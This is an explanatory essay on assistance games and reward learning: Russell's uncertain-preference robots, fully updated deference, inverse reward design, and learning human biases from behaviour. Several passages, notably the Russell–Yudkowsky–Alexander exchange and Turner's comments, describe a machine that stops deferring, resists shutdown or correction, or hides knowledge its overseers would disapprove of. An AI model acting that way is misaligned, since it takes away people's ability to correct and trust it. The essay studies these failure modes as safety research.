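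A machine can become certain of the wrong preferences if it has ruled out the true ones from the start. In Russell's example, a paperclip and a staple are together worth a dollar to Harriet. Robbie, the robot, is sure that she values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, when the true figure is 12. He offers her four paperclips for one staple, and she refuses, since she would be giving up 88 cents' worth for 48. By Robbie's assumptions, her refusal must be a mistake. It would cost her 25 cents if she valued a paperclip at 25 cents, and 50 cents if she valued it at 30. Since small mistakes are more likely than large ones, each refusal moves him towards 25 cents, until he is certain of it. He then stops asking permission and acts like a machine with a fixed, wrong objective. Russell notes that the stakes could be much higher, for example if Robbie had to weigh quality of life against length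 of life for a seriously ill Harriet.

Robbie has strong evidence that something is wrong, but Bayes' rule does not make him act on it. Suppose he uses the Boltzmann model, with β set to 0.1 for each cent of value. Even his best hypothesis, 25 cents, gives her only an 8% chance of refusing each offer. Under that hypothesis, the probability that she refuses ten in a row is less than one in a hundred billion. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses he has, and the others make her refusals even less likely.

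Russell recommends never ruling out a preference that is logically possible. Harriet might pay to get rid of staples, perhaps because she once stapled her finger to a table, so Robbie, the robot, should allow for negative values. A bell curve does this easily because it gives every number some probability. But if Harriet values paperclips at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 cents at weekends, the bell curve still rules out her true preferences, because it assumes that a single number describes them.

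The machine's assumptions can also leave out whole attributes of the world that people care about. Russell imagines a Robbie who knows that Harriet cares about the climate and has a long list of things that might concern her, such as sea level, rainfall and hurricanes. He learns how much weight she gives to each item. The colour of the sky is not on the list, because climate scientists don't usually mention it. Robbie will therefore turn the sky orange if that lets him do slightly better on the listed items.

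Robbie therefore needs a prior with room for an unlimited number of unknown attributes. When he can't explain Harriet's decisions with the attributes he knows, he should infer that another attribute is involved and try to identify it. Russell wrote in 2019 that he knew of "no working examples" of such a machine, though he thought the general idea fitted thinking in machine learning at the time.

This would probably help Robbie in the paperclip case, where he should infer from ten refusals in a row that his range is wrong. It would not help Carey's robot that confuses two actions, because that robot predicts everything correctly and so has no errors to explain. The orange sky falls between these cases. Harriet has never had to choose between sky colours, so nothing she does will puzzle Robbie until he has changed the sky or proposed changing it.

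### Evidence that never arrives

Russell's two answers leave out a third possibility, that Robbie's prior includes the truth but he never finds it. In the block-building game studied by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, the robot can't tell from the person's first block which shape she wants, because both shapes start with a block, but it can find out from later blocks. In Armstrong and Mindermann's case, the odds between compatible pairs never change from the prior, whatever Robbie observes. He may therefore never come to believe the true pair, even though giving it a nonzero probability ensures that he never rejects it.

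The hotel example shows how this affects deference. Robbie thinks that a booking is worth between −40 and +60 to Harriet. Suppose he believes with probability q that she is rational and will approve good bookings and refuse bad ones. Otherwise, he believes she is anti-rational and will do the reverse, which makes asking her worth −8. On average, asking is worth the same as asking a single Harriet who makes mistakes with probability 1 − q. Robbie should therefore ask, rather than book at once, only if q is above 18/26, or about 0.69.

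In the off-switch game Harriet's answer is final. If Robbie could hear her answer and then do as he liked, he would do best to act as follows:

| Probability that Harriet is rational | Robbie's best response to her answer |
|---|---|
| above 69% | do what she says |
| between 31% and 69% | book the hotel whatever she says |
| below 31% | do the opposite of what she says |

He has the same information about the hotel in every row. The rows differ only in what he assumes about how Harriet's choices relate to what is good for her.

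He might try to learn q by watching Harriet. In this example he could, because he believes that 60% of such bookings would be good for her, so a rational Harriet would approve about 60% of them and an anti-rational one about 40%. If he started at q = 0.5 and she approved 12 of 20 different hotels, he would raise q to about 0.84 and begin to defer. But this works only because he already believed that most of the hotels were good for her, a belief he didn't get from her choices. With a range of −50 to +50, both Harriets would approve half the hotels, so her choices would not change q.

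Robbie's deference therefore rests on a normative assumption, in Armstrong's sense, that people mostly choose what is good for them. This is very reasonable, and most designers would set q far above 0.69. But the required q rises as Robbie learns more about hotels, and reaches 0.96 when he has narrowed the range to between −5 and +25. Russell's advice never to rule anything out doesn't specify how much probability to give each possibility, and whether the machine defers here depends on that amount.

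### Is a reasonable prior enough?

Rohin Shah thought both criticisms were compelling only if the machine's beliefs about the reward were wrong. He argued that a machine with nothing left to learn should know that people like being happy and don't like being killed. Pursuing its best estimate of the reward should then lead to good outcomes, even if it no longer accepts correction. In his view, to be worried, one has to believe that researchers can't write down even a reasonable prior over reward functions, which he called "quite a strong claim".

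This is a strong claim, but some of the 2018 critics made a similar one. Christiano thought that even with unlimited data, nobody knew how to find a reasonable approximation to what a person wants. Shah added that fully updated deference could be a problem if the prior were fine but the machine's model of how people act were wrong. This is what happens in the hotel example when q is too low. A reasonable prior is enough only if it covers both what people want and how they act to get it.

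Shah described Russell's remedy more technically, as an expandable, layered prior. The machine starts with fairly simple hypotheses about what people want and adds more complicated ones when these explain the data badly. The last layer might be the universal prior, which gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express and more to those with shorter programs. Shah thought this could work in principle, but the computation might not be feasible, and it was unclear how such a machine would handle preferences that change over time.

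A third difficulty follows from the identifiability results. Because the universal prior favors simplicity, it gives the planner-reward pair with the opposite reward function about as much probability as the true pair. A machine that expanded its hypotheses to everything the prior covers would include both pairs. It would also have no reason to expand them if a simple but wrong account already fitted the data well.

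The two sides argued directly in 2022, when the blogger Scott Alexander set out the dispute in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. He illustrated Yudkowsky's point with a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People try to shut it down, arguing that they would fill the universe with good things, mostly of the right colour. The machine asks what their favourite colour is, learns that it is red, and fills the universe with red paperclips. Alexander thought the argument would still apply if the machine's final utility function differed from the human one by only 1% or 0.1%.

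Russell objected that a machine could become certain of something so bad only if its designers had given zero probability to everything except a few kinds of paperclip universe. As long as it could learn more, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He saw no problem with a machine continuing to do nothing and watch if this was guaranteed to be harmless. Otherwise, the machine would have a reason to ask about that too.

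Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops exploring well before it is certain, once further evidence is not worth the time and resources needed to get it. It can also predict when this will happen and protect itself beforehand. He expected that for any learning rule anyone could currently state, the machine's average over the remaining hypotheses would be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

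Russell also thought Alexander had undersold the progress in having a machine search for human values. Alexander had written that this only moves the problem up a level, since someone still has to write the rules for inferring preferences and get them right first time. Russell compared this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing an algorithm and proving it correct is a great advance on guessing the answer, even though the algorithm still has to be right. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule for learning preferences would almost certainly be simpler than the preferences themselves. But he said a correct rule would produce a machine nobody needed to switch off, and if the rule had a mistake, the machine would still not let anyone correct it.

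They also meant different things by "small errors." Russell argued that if the machine pursued a slightly wrong function and people still got 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would be far better off than without it. This is true, but it measures the error by its results. A function can be almost identical to Harriet's and still have terrible results if the machine pushes the missing part to an extreme. For example, Robbie could turn the sky orange if his list of climate concerns were 99% complete but left out the sky's color.

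Alexander declined to judge between Russell and Yudkowsky. He thought Yudkowsky was right if a machine could end up with an uncorrectably wrong model of what people want, and Russell was right otherwise. Carey's games and the opposite reward functions show that this can happen, but not how likely it is when careful designers use a broad prior. Neither Russell nor Yudkowsky offered evidence about that.

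Alex Turner, who had spent two summers working at CHAI, raised a different doubt in *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, written soon after Russell's book came out. He wrote that Russell had partly dealt with fully updated deference by insisting that the prior include the truth and allow for new features. But he didn't see what would stop a machine from working out everything a person would do, updating, and then refusing correction. He conceded that this might be fine if one were really confident of extracting true preferences from behaviour.

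Turner's main concern was that the approach needs one component after another to be "right enough". The machine needs a model of human error, and it also needs a way to identify the person whose preferences it should learn within its own model of the world. Designers have to specify how to do this before they know what that model will look like. If their specification is slightly wrong, the machine may infer the preferences of something that is not a person.

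Turner preferred Christiano's idea of an approval-directed agent, which estimates how highly a person would rate each possible action after long consideration and takes the action with the highest expected rating. He expected errors in these estimates to make the machine less useful but not hostile, because nobody has trained it to pursue a goal over time. A commenter replied that designers would still have to specify what "long consideration" means, so the approach was not obviously much more robust. Another pointed out that a machine that seeks approval has a reason to hide any knowledge people would disapprove of it having. Turner's comparison rests on intuition about how each design would fail, and he said he held his views on approval-directed agents lightly.

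### Priors that can grow

Researchers have since built small systems that do part of what Russell asked for. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single hidden parameter θ in an assistance game with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change. In the paper's running example, someone asks a shopping assistant to buy ingredients for a cake. Over the conversation, the request becomes a vanilla cake for twelve, then one without dairy, and later perhaps one made with particular brands. A standard assistance game would need a list of every possible shopping basket before the conversation started.

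Exact inference over such an open set is intractable, so Ma and colleagues use a large language model to approximate it. After each round of dialogue, the model proposes new sets of goals, including some that the user has only implied, and removes unlikely ones. In one version, the model compares the remaining sets two at a time, and the system estimates how likely each set is from its wins and losses. The system acts on sets whose estimated likelihood is high and fairly certain, and can ask the user about the others. In tests on shopping, household tasks and coding, mostly with simulated users, it matched users' wishes better than systems that did not track goals explicitly. Ma and colleagues do not claim that the method is optimal or converges on the right goals.

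This system comes close to the machine that Russell could not find in 2019, at least for errands. Its language model was trained on a great deal of text about what people care about, so it might well propose a goal involving the colour of the sky. But the system can consider only goals that the language model proposes, and its formal model defines reward as the number of current goals satisfied, so getting a favourite brand counts as much as avoiding dairy. Complete preferences would include how Harriet trades one off against the other.

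*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that helps someone cook and infers the dish from what the person says and does, without relying on a fixed list. A language model suggests possible dishes, adds others that fit the person's words and actions, and drops those that no longer fit. In simulated and small real-world cooking tasks, the robot made fewer mistakes than versions that used only words or only actions, and fewer than the method of Ma and colleagues.

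The robot asks a question when its uncertainty outweighs the penalty for interrupting, which is highest just after the previous question. Ghose and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, which is greatest when all the candidate dishes are equally likely, and multiply the penalty by the logarithm of the number of candidates. With two equally likely dishes, the robot asks whenever the penalty is below 1. If one dish is 90% likely and the other 10%, it asks only when the penalty is below about 0.47. With one candidate it never asks, even if that candidate is wrong. This is a small-scale example of fully updated deference, although the robot reconsiders its candidates after every action and may start asking again if the person does something unexpected.

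Other recent work still starts from a fixed list of features. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) looks for statistical signs that a person's teaching has left the importance of some features unclear, then asks about those features. It can therefore detect that it has learned nothing about, say, how close it should pass to a laptop, but only if that distance is on its list.

These systems add to or refine their hypotheses about what a person might want, but they don't test whether the person's words and actions are a good guide to it. Suppose someone asks the cooking robot for a healthy breakfast and then reaches for the chocolate chips. The robot scores each possible dish by how well it fits both the request and the action. The score doesn't distinguish a change of mind from a lapse that the person would like help avoiding.

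## How much can be learned from evidence other than ordinary choices?

Besides choosing between options while Robbie watches, Harriet gives him instructions, pushes his arm away from a hot pan, switches him off in a panic, and lines up her shoes by the front door. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) write in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that people leak "information left and right" about what they want. Researchers at Berkeley have worked out how a machine could use several of these signals as evidence about a reward function. Whether this answers the critics of 2018 depends on what the signals add to ordinary choices.

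### A written objective as evidence

Russell wants engineers to stop building machines around fixed goals, but people will go on writing goals down, and what they write is informative. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward function as evidence about the true one. In its example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly, keeping to dirt paths rather than grass where possible. She writes a function that works well for dirt and grass, but the robot then operates in a world that also contains lava. Because she never thought about lava, the value her function gives it is accidental, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight through it.

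The method assumes that designers tend to write functions that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. Let w* be the true weights on features such as grass and lava, w̃ the weights the designer wrote, and M̃ the training environment. Then

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × w*·φ̃)

where φ̃ counts how much of each feature the robot meets, on average, when it follows w̃ in M̃. This is Boltzmann rationality again, with β now measuring how good the designer is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule gives the robot's belief about the true weights:

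P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β × w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

Z(w*) sums the same exponential over every function she might have written, and is very hard to compute exactly. In one approximation, the robot works out how the written function would make it behave in training, treats this behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and runs ordinary IRL.

The training environment contains no lava, so the count for lava is zero whatever reward function the designer writes, and the true weight on lava drops out of both the exponential and Z. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot learns nothing about lava from the function. It does learn about grass, which the designer had to consider.

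This uncertainty does not by itself keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the safe route takes 10 steps and a short cut takes 6, one of them across lava. Each step reduces the reward by 1, and the robot thinks crossing the lava is equally likely to add 10 or subtract 10. The short cut then has a reward of −6 on average and −16 at worst, while the safe route always has a reward of −10.

| What the robot believes about lava | Plans for the average | Plans for the worst case |
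|---|---|---|
| worth 0, as the written function happens to say | crosses it | crosses it |
| worth −10 or +10 | crosses it | goes round |

The robot goes round only if it is both uncertain and risk-averse. In an appendix, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that maximising expected reward under a distribution is the same as maximising the distribution's mean reward function, so it ignores the uncertainty they had worked to obtain. In a 2021 interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that maximising expected reward would not differ much in practice from following the written function.

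In their experiments the robot therefore drew a sample of possible weights from its belief and planned for the worst of them. On test maps that were 5% lava, it ran into lava much less often than a literal robot. This also worked when the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements whose typical values depended on the terrain. All the methods did worse when the designer defined her function on the output of a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and targets.

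Planning for the worst case also needs a reference point. Adding a constant to a reward function does not change which behaviour is best under it, but it can change which function counts as the worst. Designers therefore have to pick something that has the same value under every candidate function, and the robot falls back on that when it is very unsure. If they pick the starting position, the robot tends to stay put. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that to get different behaviour when the robot doesn't know what to do, "you have to say what to do in that case".

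The inference only makes the robot uncertain about lava, and the designers decide separately what it should do when uncertain. Making it cautious has a drawback, because it would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell sensibly defended risk aversion as a way to build in prior knowledge about catastrophic failures without spelling it out, but nothing the designer wrote supports that risk aversion.

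Inverse reward design offers some help with Russell's orange-sky example, in which nothing warns Robbie that his list of Harriet's concerns is incomplete until the sky is at stake. If his instructions came from someone who had only considered blue skies, he would have a reason to doubt them beforehand, and if he were risk-averse he would leave the sky alone. But his candidate functions must include some in which the sky's color matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't be expected to work well unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the truth.

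### What an unbroken vase shows

People seldom mention the things they want left alone, because those things are usually fine already. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) proposes inferring such preferences from the state of the environment. A room that people have been living in already reflects what they want, so a robot can learn something about their preferences from the room before it has seen anyone act.

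Their main example is a room with a vase in the middle. Harriet asks the robot to go to the purple door and forgets to add that it should not break the vase. The robot sees that the vase is intact and asks what sort of person would have left it that way. It considers every history that could have ended in the present state s₀, and adds up their probabilities:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ), over all histories ending in s₀

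Here θ is the set of weights in Harriet's reward function, and the human model is a version of Boltzmann rationality. The algorithm searches for the θ that makes the room's present state most probable. It starts with a guess at θ, computes how Harriet would have acted if the guess were right, and weights each possible history by its probability given the present state. It then raises the weights on features more common in those histories than the guess predicts, lowers the others, and repeats. Finally, it adds the inferred reward to the task's reward function, with a parameter that sets the balance between them.

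The intact vase is informative because Harriet would be more likely to break it if she didn't care about it. Suppose that each time she crosses the room, she has a 50% chance of knocking it over if she doesn't care and a 5% chance if she does. If the robot initially considers both possibilities equally likely, one crossing that leaves the vase intact raises the probability that she cares to about 66%, and five such crossings raise it to about 96%. But if her usual route goes nowhere near the vase, it will survive whether she cares or not, and the probability stays at 50%.

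Both effects appeared in experiments in small grid worlds. The robot avoided a vase near Harriet's usual path but broke an isolated one far from it. When the robot did not know where she had started, it considered histories in which she might have hit the distant vase, and so avoided it. Shah and colleagues compared this robot with others that penalise changes to their surroundings. Those robots spared both vases but, unlike the new algorithm, could not learn from two apples in a basket that Harriet wanted apples picked.

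In another test, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was missing. The algorithm correctly inferred that Harriet wanted the train to run, but it also wrongly inferred that she did not want batteries. The robot still behaved correctly and put the remaining battery in the train. The two preferences are almost impossible to tell apart from the state of that room, but the difference could matter in another room.

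The inference also depends on how long the robot thinks Harriet has been at work. Two apples picked in a few minutes suggest that she likes apples, while two in a month suggest that she hardly cares. The method also misses things that people value but did not bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which is there in spite of human action, so their algorithm would not infer that anybody wants it. They thought this limitation mattered little for household robots but might matter for more capable machines. It is also a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn complete preferences.

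The original algorithm needed a full description of how the environment works and a hand-written list of features. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced these with learned models that simulate a person's actions backwards in time. In a physics simulator, their algorithm reproduced a skill from a single snapshot of a body performing it. The snapshot came from a performer with an optimal policy, so the experiment tested whether the method scales, but not how well it handles human error.

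### One formula for many signals

Jeon and colleagues noticed that methods like these have the same structure. In each, a person picks an option from some set, and the machine asks what else she could have picked. They write the probability of her choice c* as

P(c* | r, C) = exp(β × E[r(ψ(c*))]) / Σ exp(β × E[r(ψ(c))]), summing over every c in C

C is the set of options. The grounding function ψ translates each option into something the robot might do, so that the reward function r can assign it a value. When a person compares two routes on a screen, C contains those two routes and ψ leaves them unchanged. C and ψ are less obvious for other signals. The formula covers nine kinds of feedback from earlier work, including written reward functions and, after a small change to the method, the state of a room.

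The off-switch gives Harriet two options, pressing it or doing nothing. Pressing it corresponds to Robbie standing still from then on, and doing nothing corresponds to whatever he was about to do. Suppose β = 1 and Robbie thinks his plan is equally likely to be 3 units worse for her than standing still or 1 unit better. She would press the switch 95% of the time if the plan is worse and 27% of the time if it is better. If she presses it, Robbie's probability that the plan was bad rises from 50% to 78%, and he can use what he learned on later tasks too.

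If she doesn't press it, the probability falls to 6%. This is strong evidence of approval, but only if she was watching. If she was in the garden, she had no choice to make, and Robbie has mistaken her absence for approval. Jeon and colleagues warn that a machine that can't observe the set of options may get it wrong and then infer the wrong reward.

What can be learned from a spoken instruction can depend heavily on the set of instructions the speaker could have given. Suppose Robbie can stand still or cross a stream by a bridge, and Harriet says "keep out of the water". Taken literally, the instruction allows both, but if she had wanted him to stand still, she could have said so. Let the outcome she wants be worth 2 to her and the other 0, and let Robbie value an instruction at the average of the outcomes it allows. If "stand still" was the only other thing she might have said, she would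 choose "keep out of the water" 73% of the time when she wants him to cross and 27% when she doesn't. If Robbie began at 50%, he should therefore be 73% confident that she wants him to cross.

If Harriet might also have said "use the bridge", she would say "keep out of the water" 24% of the time in either case, and Robbie would learn nothing about which she wants. The two calculations differ only in Robbie's assumption about what else she might have said, and no one can list all the sentences a person might have used.

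### Does more evidence narrow the candidates?

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts, Russell and colleagues calculate how much ambiguity different kinds of evidence leave even with unlimited data. They treat a source of evidence as a function f from reward functions to data. Data from the source cannot distinguish two reward functions R₁ and R₂ if f(R₁) = f(R₂).

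Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two sources can distinguish some pair of reward functions that the other can't, using both leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone. For example, suppose there are four candidates, A, B, C and D. Demonstrations show only whether the true one is in {A, B} or {C, D}, and comparisons show only whether it is in {A, C} or {B, D}. Together they identify a single candidate. This result gives the reply to the critics some mathematical support. But Skalse and colleagues also found that most of the usual sources have similar kinds of ambiguity when the environment stays the same, so they suggest collecting data in several environments.

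Noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. If Harriet always picks tea over coffee, Robbie learns only that she prefers it, not by how much. If she picks tea 88% of the time and β = 1, he can infer that tea is worth 2 units more to her. But that number depends entirely on the assumption that her choices follow the Boltzmann formula. If her lapses have some other pattern, the number is wrong, and observing more choices won't correct it.

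A reward function that fits all the data can also fail when circumstances change. Suppose a short cut is muddy half the time, and Harriet's behaviour shows that taking it is worth 0 to her on average. Dry ground might be worth 5 and mud −5, or the reverse. The difference doesn't matter until a wet winter makes the path muddy every day, when the data no longer show whether Robbie should take it. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for reward functions that depend on where an action leads. This is a bigger problem for the ambitious target than for a narrow one, because a very capable machine would cause many of the new circumstances itself.

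All these results assume that the learning method correctly models how people produce the data. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem drops that assumption, and it still applies to the new kinds of evidence, because writing a reward function, tidying a room and pressing a switch are all part of a person's policy. The shared formula is built on Boltzmann rationality, so it has the same sign ambiguity. An anti-rational Harriet with opposite tastes fits all nine kinds of feedback at once, as well as the real Harriet does.

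One advantage of having several kinds of evidence is that Robbie needs fewer assumptions about Harriet's reliability. Suppose he assumes only that she answers direct comparisons better than chance. This fixes the sign of r, and he can then use r to estimate how reliable she is when she gives instructions or demonstrates a task, without separately assuming that she is better than chance at either. He still needs to know the options and the grounding for each kind of evidence, and his conclusions depend heavily on the assumption about comparisons.

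Combining signals can also make the machine more confident without making it any more likely to be right. Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the separate signals, which is correct if the signals are independent once the reward is known. Suppose that Bob, from Steinhardt and Evans's essay, smokes, tells people he enjoys it, turns down treatment and keeps ashtrays all over his flat. If each fact favours "Bob values smoking" over "Bob would rather stop" by 4 to 1, multiplying them gives odds of 256 to 1. But if all four facts result from the same addiction, together they may be little stronger evidence than one of them.

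### What people say they want

Speech seems the most promising kind of evidence, because it can directly separate a preference from a mistake. Bob might say, "I smoke, but I wish I didn't." A machine couldn't learn that from his cigarettes, his ashtray or his use of an off-switch. But speech is also behaviour, and to believe Bob, the machine has to assume that he is sincere and knows his own mind. If he is in denial, he may sincerely say that he is happy as he is.

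Hadfield-Menell described the same difficulty to Filan at the level of the brain. A pattern of neural activity that reliably predicts what someone will do next might be anticipation of ice cream, and so represent a goal, or it might trigger a tic that the person dislikes and can't stop. He said observation can't distinguish the two without normative assumptions. He also thought people could supply only limited normative information, since working out what kind of person you want to be takes time and effort and can be distressing. The best assistant would therefore stop asking before it knew everything, even if it could in principle learn it all.

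Speech is still very useful when a person knows what she wants and her actions are ambiguous. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, study a driver who nudges the wheel of a semi-autonomous car near a construction zone. She may want to avoid the cones, or to change lanes. If she also says "Stay far from the cones!", the car can tell which. A language model reads the remark and estimates which features it concerns, how far their weights should move, and how clear the remark is. For a single feature, the method's assumptions imply

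change in weight = (Δ + kμ) / (k + p)

where Δ is how much the driver's nudge changed that feature and μ is the change that the language model thinks she asked for. The number k is higher when the remark is clearer. The number p measures resistance to change, and is small for features she mentioned and very large for the rest. The nudge may have altered the car's distance from a puddle as well, but she said nothing about puddles, so that weight barely moves. In simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, the method reduced errors in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with using nudges alone or combining the two signals by simpler rules.

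A full Bayesian treatment would need a model of how people's preferences affect what they say. Abi Nader and colleagues call this "not feasible" and use the language model's estimate instead. This is practical, but it leaves the assumptions about how people use words unstated inside the language model.

Ghose and colleagues built a cooking robot that gives a rough idea of what each kind of evidence contributes. In 967 simulated trials, a person made one of 30 dishes after stating two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast". The robot didn't have the list of dishes.

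| What the robot used | How often its best guess was right | Unnecessary steps per dish |
|---|---|---|
| words only | 45–56% | 11.4–13.1 |
| actions only | 50% | 11.8 |
| Ma and colleagues' dialogue method | 57% | 13.4 |
| words and actions | 58% | 4.9 |
| words, actions and questions | 75–79% | 3.1–4.1 |

Combining words with actions hardly improved the robot's best guess, but it cut unnecessary steps by more than half. The right dish was among the robot's top three guesses 98% of the time, compared with at most 90% for the other methods, so it could often do something useful for several likely dishes at once. Asking questions improved accuracy much more, and about two per dish were enough.

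*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) leaves out language to test how much a robot can infer from actions alone. The robot steers the work towards points where a person's next move will best distinguish between her possible goals. The paper still predicts that robots in real settings will need both words, to learn the broad goal, and actions, to learn how the person means to carry it out.

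These systems help with ambiguity that comes from seeing or hearing too little, but they have barely been tested on the harder problem of separating preferences from mistakes. The simulated cooks made no errors and never changed their minds, and Ghose and colleagues tried the robot with real people only three times. When someone's words and actions conflict, the formula for the car treats both as noisy readings of the same quantity. Suppose a machine used it on Bob, who says he wants to stop smoking and then lights a cigarette. If the cigarette raises the estimate of how much he values smoking by as much as his words lower it, the two cancel out and the machine learns nothing, whereas a friend would conclude that Bob wants to stop and is finding it hard.

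## Can a machine learn how people err?

Russell proposed handling irrationality by modeling how people think, starting with their main errors. Researchers at Berkeley and Oxford have since studied whether a machine could learn these errors from data, and how much harm an imperfect model of them would do. Most of their experiments use simulated people, because the experimenters can know for certain what a person wanted only if that person is simulated.

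### Learning the planner

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. People tend to underestimate how long work takes, so the student probably wanted to finish on time. A machine that instead attributed the delay to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

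In "On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn from behaviour how a person plans, instead of choosing one explanation in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that this is impossible without assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. That would also be true of a person who always chose what she wanted least, so they needed a second assumption. In one version they assumed that the person is close to optimal, and in the other that the machine already knows what she wants in some of the tasks.

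They tested both versions on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, were over- or underconfident about where a step would take them, or had trouble with temptation when a small reward was nearby. Each also had a noisy counterpart that followed the Boltzmann formula, for a total of twelve. The planner was a neural network whose structure imitates step-by-step planning.

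Each method received 8,000 demonstrations. With some goals known, the network learned the planner from 7,000 of them and then searched for the rewards that best explained the other 1,000. With near-optimality assumed, it first learned to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The score was the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards. Averaging their results over the simulated people gives:

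| How the machine modelled the person | Six people without noise | Six noisy people | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| network trained to plan perfectly | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| network trained on Boltzmann choices | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| learned planner, some goals known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| learned planner, near-optimality assumed | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| perfect planning, calculated exactly | 96% | 48% | 72% |

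Learning the planner gained between 7 and 23 percentage points over a network with a fixed assumption, but Shah and colleagues thought the network's inaccuracy outweighed this gain. When the person was a perfect planner, the exact calculation recovered 98% of the reward, while the planner learned from known goals recovered only 87%. In that comparison, however, the exact calculation had the right model of the person. For two of the noisy people, the exact calculation recovered just 9%, and over all twelve people the learned planners did better.

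The assumption that people are nearly optimal mattered far more than the choice of network. When the researchers dropped it by leaving out the training on perfect planning, the share of reward recovered fell from 86% to 3%. The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks is also strong, as the researchers acknowledge, since someone may be short-sighted about food and careful about money.

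### When mistakes are informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational person is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, if the machine knows what kind of mistakes the person makes. They too simulated people, explaining that real ones would not work because an experimenter needs the person's true reward function to check the inferred one. Anyone who tries to get the true one by asking has to decide which biases affect the answer.

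They started from the rule that a perfect planner uses to value a situation s:

V(s) = max over actions a of the average of [reward + γ × V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount factor. Changing one part of the rule at a time gives a different bias:

- replacing the maximum with a noisy choice gives Boltzmann rationality;
- distorting the chances of each s′ gives optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control;
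- distorting the reward gives an aversion to losses;
- replacing the sum with the larger of its two parts gives a person who cares only about the best moment;
- lowering γ, or looking only a few steps ahead, gives short-sightedness.

In 20 small random environments, a machine with the correct human model had to identify the true reward function among 64 candidates. After watching 30 steps, it had learned more from a biased planner than from a perfect one, at some strength of every kind of bias except loss aversion.

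A machine can sometimes learn more about what a person wants when she plans imperfectly, because her behaviour can depend more on her preferences. In one maze, a distant reward is worth 4 and a nearer one is worth either 0 or 1. A perfect planner heads for the distant reward in both cases, so the machine can't learn the nearer one's value from her route. Someone who looks only five steps ahead goes for the nearer reward if it is worth 1, so her route is evidence of its value.

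The same thing happened in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, and the machine typically gave the true one a probability of about 25%, no better than guessing. With a driver who planned three steps ahead, this rose to about 50%. Under some reward functions, she overtook by going off the road, which helped the machine infer her reward function, although she is unlikely to have wanted to do this on reflection.

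This advantage depends on having the right human model. When Chan and colleagues had the machine assume that people with other biases were Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. For example, if a short-sighted person took the nearer reward, the machine would infer that the farther one could not be worth much more, even though she had never considered it.

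A roughly correct model was often enough to avoid this. If the machine knew the type of bias but not its strength, it usually did much better than with the Boltzmann assumption. It also did better when it assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness, a low discount factor when the person looked only a few steps ahead. This supports Russell's plan to begin with the main departures from rationality. But each simulated person had a single bias, while real people have many, some of which psychologists have yet to describe.

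### Options a person never considered

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered, however well the person chose among them. For example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper and larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes she compared the two infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

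A small calculation shows how far such an inference can go. Suppose Harriet dislikes walking, knows a 30-minute and a 40-minute route home, and takes the shorter one. Robbie initially thinks it equally likely that each ten minutes of walking is worth +1 or −1 to her, and uses the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

| Routes Robbie thinks she considered | Probability he gives to her liking long walks |
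|---|---|
| 30 and 40 minutes (correct) | 27% |
| 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes | 73% |
| 10, 20 and 30 minutes | 88% |

She made the best choice available to her, but in the last two rows he concludes that she probably wants the opposite of what she wants. The last row is the worst because her choice now looks like the worst on the list.

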